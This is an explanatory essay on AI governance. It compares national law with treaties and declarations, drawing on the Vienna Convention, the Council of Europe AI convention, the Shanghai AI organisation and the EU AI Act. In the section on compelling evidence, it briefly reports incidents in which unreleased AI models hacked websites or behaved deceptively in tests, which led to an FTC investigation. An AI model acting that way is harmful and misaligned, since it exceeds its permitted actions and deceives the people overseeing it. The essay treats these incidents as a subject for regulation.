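# Why international agreements on AI are harder to reach and enforce than national policy, and what makes them bind

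## National laws, treaties and declarations: the basic terms

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments that governments make to one another about how they, or the companies on their territory, will develop and use AI. Some are joint statements of principle, and some are treaties with legal force. National AI policy is what one government imposes inside its own borders. A government can pass a law, inspect the companies the law covers and fine those that break it. International agreements are usually thought to be harder to reach and enforce than national policy because no legislature, inspectorate or police force has authority over governments.

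We can introduce most of the basic terms by following one rule through both national law and international agreement. Suppose the rule bars developers from starting to train a much stronger model until outside evaluators have tested their last one. The rule would aim to stop a company from building its next system before anyone independent knows what the current one can do.

### What the rule covers

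An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The developer sets the weights in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as they go. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. For a training run, engineers measure it as the total number of arithmetic operations. The chips sit in data centres, which are large buildings with high-capacity power supplies and cooling. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model at the frontier can fall well behind it within months.

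"Much stronger" is the hard phrase to define in the rule. A drafter who wants a number will think of compute first, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The rule could then cover any run that uses, say, five times the compute of the developer's last one. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a scientific review by more than 100 experts, also attributes recent progress to better algorithms and larger, better datasets. A developer could therefore stay under the compute limit and still produce a much stronger model. The drafter has to accept that gap or let an official judge capability directly.

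The rule would affect few companies at first. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei leads China's effort to produce its own chips, in much smaller numbers. Because the leading developers are in the United States and China, an agreement between those two countries is the natural test case.

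### The rule as a national law

In the United States, both houses of Congress would pass the rule as a bill and the president would sign it. The statute would probably state the rule in a few lines and leave the rest to a regulator, a government agency with power to apply the law. The agency would define "much stronger", decide who counts as an outside evaluator and say what a test must include. A developer that thought the agency had gone beyond the statute could sue, and a court would decide what the statute means. A developer that started its run early would face a fine or a court order to stop. If the rule worked badly, Congress could amend or repeal it.

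China's constitution gives legislative power to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, a smaller permanent body that acts for it between sessions. The text appears in the *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice* (2012), by the British and Singaporean law institutes BIICL and CIL. China's legislative institutions differ from the American ones, but in both countries a law applies to developers whether or not they agree to it, while a treaty binds a state only if the state consents.

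### The rule as an agreement between two governments

If the United States and China want the rule to cover developers in both countries, they first have to decide what kind of commitment to make. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard rulebook, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether an agreement is a treaty therefore depends much less on its title than on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Governments often use the word "declaration" to signal that they did not, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong that Britain and China made in 1984 is a treaty. Apart from such exceptions, a declaration is a joint statement that creates no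 legal obligation.

The rank of the people who make an agreement doesn't determine whether it is binding either. Under Article 7 a head of state can commit the state without special authorisation, but two presidents can also reach an understanding that isn't legally binding. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The testing rule would need far more exact wording.

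Suppose the two governments choose a treaty. Negotiators settle the wording and each side signs. A signature alone can bind the parties on routine matters (Article 12), but for a treaty this important they would almost certainly sign subject to ratification (Article 14). Signing then fixes the text and shows a willingness to proceed. It also obliges each signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification, unless it makes clear that it will not join (Article 18). A government that signed the testing rule and then urged its companies to rush through one last untested run would have trouble reconciling that with Article 18.

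Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty it has signed. The *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signing and ratification lets governments win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify. In China, under the 1990 treaty law that BIICL and CIL reproduce, the State Council (the cabinet) examines the signed text, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify, and the president ratifies in line with that decision. The Standing Committee does this routinely. At the session described in China Daily's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2025), it ratified criminal judicial assistance treaties, including one with Zimbabwe, alongside a revised maritime law.

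The two governments then exchange their instruments of ratification, the signed documents that prove consent. The treaty enters into force on the date its text sets or, if the text sets none, once every negotiating state has consented (Article 24). From then on, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26), though no police force can compel them to.

So far the treaty binds only the two governments, so each needs the rule in its own law to reach developers. American courts apply some treaty provisions directly, which are called self-executing, but others require an act of Congress. A rule that depends on a regulator, approved evaluators and fines would surely require one. Congress would therefore have to pass much the same statute as it would without a treaty, and the agency would have to define the same terms. If Congress failed to act, the United States could not cite its own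 law as an excuse for breaching the treaty (Article 27). Congress could also pass a conflicting law years later. As ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains, the new law would prevail within the United States but put the country in breach of the treaty, so American courts try hard to read the two as consistent.

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). A developer could therefore train its next model in a third country unless American or Chinese law also covered its work abroad.

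A state that accepts most of a treaty can try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that conflict with its purpose. Reservations are convenient when a treaty has dozens of parties, because a state that raises no objection within twelve months generally counts as having accepted them (Article 20). A reservation to a treaty between two parties is in effect a new offer. If the US Senate consented to a treaty with China on condition that the testing rule not cover models built for the armed forces, China would have to agree to the change, and under Article 21 it would gain the same exemption towards the United States.

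The United Nations' status list for the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* includes examples of these terms. It lists 118 parties. China joined in 1997 by accession, which has the same effect as ratification for a state that did not sign earlier. China made a reservation to Article 66, which allows one side to take certain disputes about ending a treaty to a court or conciliation. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified.

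The Convention would therefore not strictly govern a treaty between the two. This makes less practical difference than it might, because American courts and the executive branch generally regard the Convention as reflecting customary international law on many matters, according to Mulligan's guide for the US Congress, *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Customary law consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. The Senate may be less convinced. In 2016, one witness told a Senate committee that senators thought the Convention departed from custom in important respects.

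### American agreements without a Senate vote

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than everyone else, to mean an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of the country's binding international agreements are instead executive agreements, which the president concludes without that vote. Other governments regard these as treaties with the same legal force as any other. Non-binding instruments, by contrast, carry only political and moral weight.

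| American form | Approval at home | Binding between states? | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | In modern practice, the president alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An act of Congress | Yes | The president, according to the executive branch, unless the act restricts this |
| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | The Senate's consent to the earlier treaty | Yes | Depends on the earlier treaty and the Senate's conditions |
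| Sole executive agreement | The president's own constitutional powers | Yes | The president alone |
| Non-binding instrument | The president, though Congress disputes how far this power goes | No | The president alone |

A sole executive agreement looks like a weak basis for the testing rule. Courts have held that such an agreement gives way to a conflicting federal statute on matters that the Constitution expressly leaves to Congress, and regulating large companies is mostly that kind of matter. A congressional-executive agreement fits better because one act of Congress could both approve the deal with China and impose the rule on American developers. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way.

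The Senate might object, because in approving several arms control treaties it declared that it would consider agreements that limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Practice has been less strict. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic offensive arms, in 1972, was a congressional-executive agreement, and a 1961 statute allows arms limits through either a treaty or further legislation. It is also unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament, since the same model can write software for a bank and for an air force. Courts would probably decline to settle the dispute. When opponents of NAFTA claimed that it should have gone through the Senate as a treaty, an appeals court held that this was a political question, which judges could not decide.

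China also has simpler procedures. Under its 1990 law, some agreements need only the State Council's approval, and others need only be filed after signature. The Standing Committee must decide on agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law and those that the parties have made subject to ratification.

### Leaving

A state may withdraw from a treaty as the text allows, or at any time if all the parties agree (Article 54). If the text has no exit clause, a state has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give twelve months' notice (Article 56). Drafters of the testing rule would want to write their own exit clause. AI changes quickly, and neither government would want to stay bound for a year after it stopped trusting the other. But a much shorter notice period could end before the remaining party had finished preparing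 its own training run.

There are two other ways to leave a treaty. If one side commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, by violating a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end it (Article 60). A fundamental change of circumstances can also sometimes justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it and it radically transforms what they still have to do (Article 62). A sudden jump in AI capability would be unlikely to qualify, since the parties would have adopted the treaty precisely because they expected models to get stronger.

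These obligations between states are separate from the question of who inside the United States may decide to leave a treaty, which the Constitution does not address. According to Mulligan, presidents and Congress shared the power to end treaties in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth it became normal for the president to act alone. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and again when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. The courts dismissed both cases without deciding who was right. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers concluded that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the president left the Open Skies Treaty. Their opinion binds only the executive branch, and some scholars think it overstates the president's power.

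A two-thirds vote in the Senate therefore makes an agreement harder to enter without making it much harder to leave. The statute that puts the rule into American law is harder to undo, because only another act of Congress can repeal it. If a president withdrew from the agreement with China, American developers would still have to wait for their test results unless Congress changed the law or the statute tied that duty to the agreement. In China, the Standing Committee decides on both ratifying treaties and ending ratified ones, so formally Xi could not withdraw alone. But the Communist Party directs both the Standing Committee and the presidency, so this requirement is probably less of an obstacle than it looks.

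## What it means for an agreement to bind

Suppose the United States and China ratify the testing rule and pass the laws it requires. The agreement then legally binds both governments, because breaking it would violate international law. A state that breaks it has a duty to stop the violation and repair the harm, and the injured state may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending some of its own obligations. Breaking a declaration has none of these legal consequences, though a government can still lose goodwill by doing so.

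People also say that an agreement binds when it changes what a state does. Legal force doesn't determine whether an agreement binds in this second sense. If American and Chinese developers already waited for outside tests before every large training run, a treaty requiring those tests would legally bind both governments without changing what anyone did.

### Compliance, depth and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches the terms of an agreement, whatever caused it. Depth is how far an agreement makes a state act differently from how it would have acted without it. Suppose a country's developers plan ten large training runs and, without an agreement, would wait for outside tests before two of them. A treaty that required tests before only those two runs would get full compliance but have no depth. A second treaty might require tests before all ten runs and get them before seven,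 including the original two. Its compliance rate would be 70%, but it would have changed five runs. Newspapers would probably still report the first treaty as the more successful one, because the second was violated three times.

Compliance is also much easier to measure than a treaty's effect. Inspectors could count the seven runs, but the figure of two is a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that states keep most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

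The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is a fairly pure example of an agreement that states kept while giving up almost nothing. It bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. The United States and the Soviet Union complied fully, but they had put no weapons there and preferred to keep their underwater missiles on submarines, which can move and which the treaty does not restrict.

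The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows the reverse. It required its parties to destroy their entire stockpiles by 2012 at the latest. Russia, which had declared the world's largest stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023. Both therefore breached the treaty for years while carrying out one of the largest acts of disarmament in history. Russia's compliance was probably incomplete even after 2017, since Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. It is harder to say how much of this disarmament the treaty caused. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty probably changed Russia's behaviour more.

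Effectiveness is how far an agreement reduces the problem it was meant to solve. An agreement can change behaviour a great deal without being very effective. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships. But the treaty capped the size of each cruiser and not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A rule requiring tests for AI models above a compute threshold could be ineffective in the same way if developers complied by staying below the threshold and used better algorithms to build stronger models.

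### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal form also comes in degrees. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides it into obligation, precision and delegation.

*The Concept of Legalization* defines obligation as states being legally bound by rules or commitments, so that the general rules of international law also apply. Obligation is strongest in an unconditional treaty duty, weaker in a duty with escape clauses, and weakest in a text whose signatories expressly deny any intent to be legally bound.

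Precision means a rule defines exactly what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. "Developers shall test much stronger models" is imprecise. "No developer shall begin a run using more than five times the compute of its last one until an approved evaluator has filed a report" is far more precise, though it leaves open who approves the evaluator.

Delegation means giving third parties authority to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. A forum where governments consult one another involves little delegation. A body that gathers information, monitors the parties or gives non-binding rulings involves a moderate amount, and a court or an agency with independent power involves the most.

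These components can vary separately. An arms treaty can specify every type of missile and still leave each side to judge the other's conduct. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision can even reduce delegation. If the testing rule set the compute threshold, an international agency would have less to decide than if the rule used only the words "much stronger" and left the agency to define them.

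The scheme grades the form of an agreement but does not measure its depth. The Seabed Treaty, for example, would score well on obligation and fairly well on precision. The scheme is still useful for AI because people often call an agreement "binding" when only one of the three scores is high. The table compares the Chemical Weapons Convention with three other instruments: a European-led treaty on AI and human rights, an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai, and the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War declaration on security and human rights.

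| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | High | High: named chemicals and fixed deadlines | Moderate to high: a permanent inspectorate |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | High once in force | Low: mostly broad principles | Low: the parties discuss one another's reports |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | High once in force, but mainly about running the organisation | High on voting, low on AI | Low to moderate: a council that can outvote a member |
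| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Lowest: the signatories disclaimed legal force | High on notice of military exercises, low on most other subjects | Low: follow-up conferences |

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. In *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, announced it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

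Its main duties are general. Each party must make sure the use of AI respects human rights and does not undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. It must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must have somewhere to complain. Governments must also have procedures for identifying and reducing risks. They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one.

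A party can meet these duties by adopting new measures or maintaining existing ones. This makes the treaty easier to join and means a state with strong laws on privacy and discrimination may have little left to do.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and the party must declare which it will do. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations that governments have made so far. Norway chose to apply the obligations directly. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The European Union said it would apply the obligations through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024,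 before the convention opened for signature.

Three exclusions matter more for frontier models. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect other international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new frontier model would mostly fall under this last exclusion, so ratification by the United States would not delay training runs there.

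The governments monitor the treaty themselves, meeting as a Conference of the Parties to discuss how it is working. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties must also set up or designate independent bodies at home to oversee compliance. The conference cannot fine anyone, and the convention creates no court of its own. People in most member states can already take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but under a different treaty.

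The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. China has not signed. It took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the convention enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

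### The agreement to found a world AI organisation

China has its own treaty, which establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that others, including Georgia, signed later that month. Georgia has also signed the European convention. It could sign both because neither text requires anything that the other forbids.

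China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation now had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *China takes the lead in approving the agreement* (2026).

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed it article by article, worried that the organisation could start work with three members and wait years for the rest. The organisation covers only civilian AI, and its purposes include widening access to AI, cooperating on AI development and addressing AI risks. Its functions are to match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, build skills, coordinate national strategies and technical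 standards, and support open-source development.

The exact provisions concern the organisation itself. Its council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With all 38 founding members in the organisation, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Members must pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and a member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice. These are legal duties, so a state that stopped paying would be in breach.

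Magliveras describes no provision that limits what a member may train, sell or deploy. When the agreement was signed, Chinese state television assured countries that joining would put no "unnecessary" constraints or limits on their AI development, in a report that appeared in Haikou Net's *Three areas of work for the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thought the organisation looked mostly like a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries.

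Magliveras suggests that the organisation might one day adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. If members accepted that power, and a two-thirds vote were enough to use it, a government could be bound by an AI rule it had voted against. That would delegate more authority than the European convention does. But the United States is not a member, and it is hard to imagine China letting an organisation it built in Shanghai restrict Chinese developers.

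### The Helsinki Final Act

In 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act but deliberately gave it no legal force. The text states that it is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, the usual step for a treaty.

The Soviet government wanted the Helsinki Final Act mainly because it recognised Europe's post-war borders as inviolable. In return it agreed to respect human rights and made promises on family reunification, travel and information. Soviet newspapers printed the full text. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document how the government was breaking these commitments, and similar groups followed elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Western governments used the follow-up conferences to raise individual cases.

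Compliance was poor for a decade. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 the authorities had arrested or exiled so many of the Moscow group that the remaining members dissolved it. Daniel Thomas nonetheless argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act helped to end communist rule, because it gave scattered opponents a common standard that their own governments had endorsed. Other historians give far more weight to economic decline and to Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force. The Final Act's share of the credit will remain uncertain, because we can't know how the 1980s would have gone without it.

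The effects of the military provisions are easier to trace. The Final Act called for 21 days' voluntary notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 the same states adopted another document without legal force, which lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and let them inspect one another's exercises on site. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections after decades of resisting them on its territory.

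Binding law also played some part in Helsinki's success, though. Charter 77, the Czechoslovak dissident movement, relied on both the Final Act and the two UN human rights covenants, treaties that Czechoslovakia had ratified and published in its own law. The Final Act itself called on states bound by the covenants to fulfil them. The dissidents used the treaties to show that their government had a legal duty, and the Final Act to get foreign governments' attention.

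### Whether legal force matters by itself

Those who think a treaty binds states more than a declaration does usually point to ratification, courts and reputation. Ratification makes a government show that it has support at home before the agreement takes effect. A US president who can win 67 Senate votes for a treaty on AI testing is a more credible partner than one who has only signed a declaration. Courts can hold a government to the laws it passes to carry out the treaty. Breaking a treaty should also damage a state's reputation more than breaking a declaration, because the state cannot claim that it never meant to be bound.

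All three effects are weaker than they sound for a treaty between the United States and China. The Communist Party directs China's legislature, so a vote there reveals little about domestic support, and the Senate's consent would probably not stop a later president from withdrawing. American courts would mostly enforce an act of Congress rather than the treaty itself. A government that believed it was about to fall behind in AI might well decide that the lead mattered more than its reputation.

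The sceptics' main argument is that governments accept legal force most readily where they don't expect to want to breach an agreement, and weaken the terms where they do, because legal force makes a breach more damaging. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observed that states often prefer softer agreements, with vaguer rules, weaker obligations or less delegation. These are easier to reach and leave room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Both AI treaties fit the sceptics' account well. The European convention leaves out defence and most research before release, and the only party to ratify it so far had already passed the law it intends to use. The Shanghai agreement creates duties to pay and to give notice.

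Binding treaties are not always weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding, precise and demanding, and its inspectors can enter chemical plants. Even a shallow treaty can constrain its parties later. If the European Union wanted to repeal large parts of its AI Act after the Council of Europe's AI convention entered into force, it would have to show the other parties how else it was meeting its obligations. The convention could therefore make a later retreat more awkward even if it changed nothing when the EU ratified it.

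Negotiators on the testing rule would therefore have to watch what they gave up to make it legally binding. If China or the United States would agree to a treaty only if it exempted military models and let each government define "much stronger" for itself, a precise, nonbinding declaration with published test results might delay more training runs than the treaty would.

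## Whether national AI policy is easier to make and enforce

If the testing rule were only an American law, Congress would not need China's agreement to any of its terms, and no developer could win an exemption by refusing to sign. The usual argument that national policy is easier than international agreement has four premises:

1. A legislature can bind those who voted against a law.
2. An authority can compel evidence from those it regulates.
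3. It can impose penalties larger than the gain from breaking the law.
4. Those it regulates cannot easily leave.

A treaty between the United States and China would have none of these advantages over the two governments.

### Binding those who object

The European Union has 27 member states, but for companies its AI Act works much like a national law. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of task. Developers could sign the code to show that they were meeting the act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds it, whereas a government that refuses to join a treaty has no obligations under it.

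A law also applies in the constituencies of legislators who voted against it. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved delays to parts of the act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new dates apply throughout the EU.

A law can still be hard to pass under majority rule. In the United States, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature. A treaty needs only seven more senators than that, for a two-thirds vote, and doesn't need a House vote. A treaty on AI testing would be harder to make than a national testing policy mainly because it would need China's consent in addition to the statute that the national policy would need.

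By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

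Anthropic, one of the companies that such a law would cover, has asked for something close to the testing rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

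The federal government relies partly on promises. The White House accord that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it self-regulatory. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord resembles a declaration between governments, except that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could accuse a company of deception if it falsely told the public that it had kept such a promise.

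### How long the AI Act has taken

The AI Act is the most extensive law on AI in force anywhere, and it will have taken more than seven years from proposal to full application. Most of the dates below come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, which the service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
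| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply, including one on AI tools that make nude images of real people |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply, 16 months later than planned |
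| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply, a year later than planned |

Much of the delay concerned technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act, so companies wanted to see the standards before the rules took effect. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. National governments were also slow to set up the offices that would apply the rules. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the delays final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo considers the act too demanding and thinks the amendments mainly gave the EU more time.

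Treaties can be quicker to make than legislation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force less than three months after their final talks opened in 1963. Once governments agree on the substance, a treaty between a few of them can be short, whereas the AI Act had to work for thousands of companies making very different products.

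### Compelling evidence

Governments can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, but they lack this power over each other. A clear recent example of the power is the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency began it in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long, asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

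A company can object to such a demand, but if it simply refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to order it to comply. Anyone who ignores the order risks punishment for contempt of court. No international body could issue a demand like this to an American or Chinese developer. Even the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter a plant only if the country's government lets them in.

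The FTC's power is of limited use for AI safety because it covers only unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. It would clearly cover a company that exaggerated the safety of its chatbot, but it might not cover one that started a dangerous training run on a model no customer had ever used. The FTC could still learn a great deal about the run from the documents, but it might have no legal power to stop it.

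The Commission's powers are better suited to frontier models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those aren't enough. Companies have had more reason to be open in these talks since August 2026, when the office gained the power to require answers.

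### Whether penalties exceed the gain

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is larger than the gain from breaking the law, *G*. Here *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and fines the company, and *F* is the size of the fine.

In the European Commission's text of the act, Article 101 caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the chance of a fine were 50%, the expected fine would be at most €600 million, or 1.5% of turnover. A few months' lead with a much stronger model could easily be worth more than that. The company can also defend itself before the Commission decides, and then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court may increase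 it instead.

The Commission has a stronger sanction under Article 93, which lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market would take away much of what a company hoped to gain from the breach. But a recall would have little effect on a model that a developer used only inside its own laboratories in California, perhaps to help design the next one. The testing rule is meant to slow down that kind of use, among other main aims.

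American penalties are weaker still. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. However, investigations and lawsuits also burden companies. Curi reported that Anthropic had warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

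The third premise is therefore true of what governments could do to companies, but only partly true of what they have done. Congress could set fines at half of a company's turnover or make an untested training run a crime. Governments can't raise the penalties on one another in a comparable way, because a state that breaks a treaty faces only the consequences other states are willing to impose.

### Whether companies can leave

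The AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. A company that moves abroad escapes the act only if it also gives up its European customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Threats to leave may still have some influence on legislators drafting a law, even when hardly any company would carry them out.

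A country can keep its AI companies from leaving and still fail to control the technology. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) distinguishes between regulating how people use AI within a country, which he thinks is feasible and already happening, and regulating the development of more capable models. He argues that national rules can make a country's own developers more open and accountable but cannot limit what developers elsewhere build. He points out that the knowledge is public, anyone can rent chips, and finished models can be copied in seconds.

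Koonin is right about models that are a year or two behind the frontier, but he understates how hard it is to move frontier training abroad. It requires huge numbers of specialised chips and a few very skilled teams, and most of both are in the United States. An American testing rule would therefore delay most of the world's leading developers at first. How long that remained true would depend on how quickly developers in China and elsewhere caught up.

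### Money, expertise and foreign rivals

A regulator with all the legal powers it needs may still lack the money to use them well. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, cites €1 billion for implementing and enforcing the EU's AI Act and £100 million over two years for Britain's AI Safety Institute. It contrasts these sums with an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026.

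The AI Act contains no budget of €1 billion, so that sum probably covers more than enforcement. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models but has no power to regulate. The $527 billion goes mostly on data centres and chips, and a regulator doesn't need to match that spending, just as a tax office doesn't need to match the turnover of the companies it audits. The testing rule could also require developers to pay for their own evaluations.

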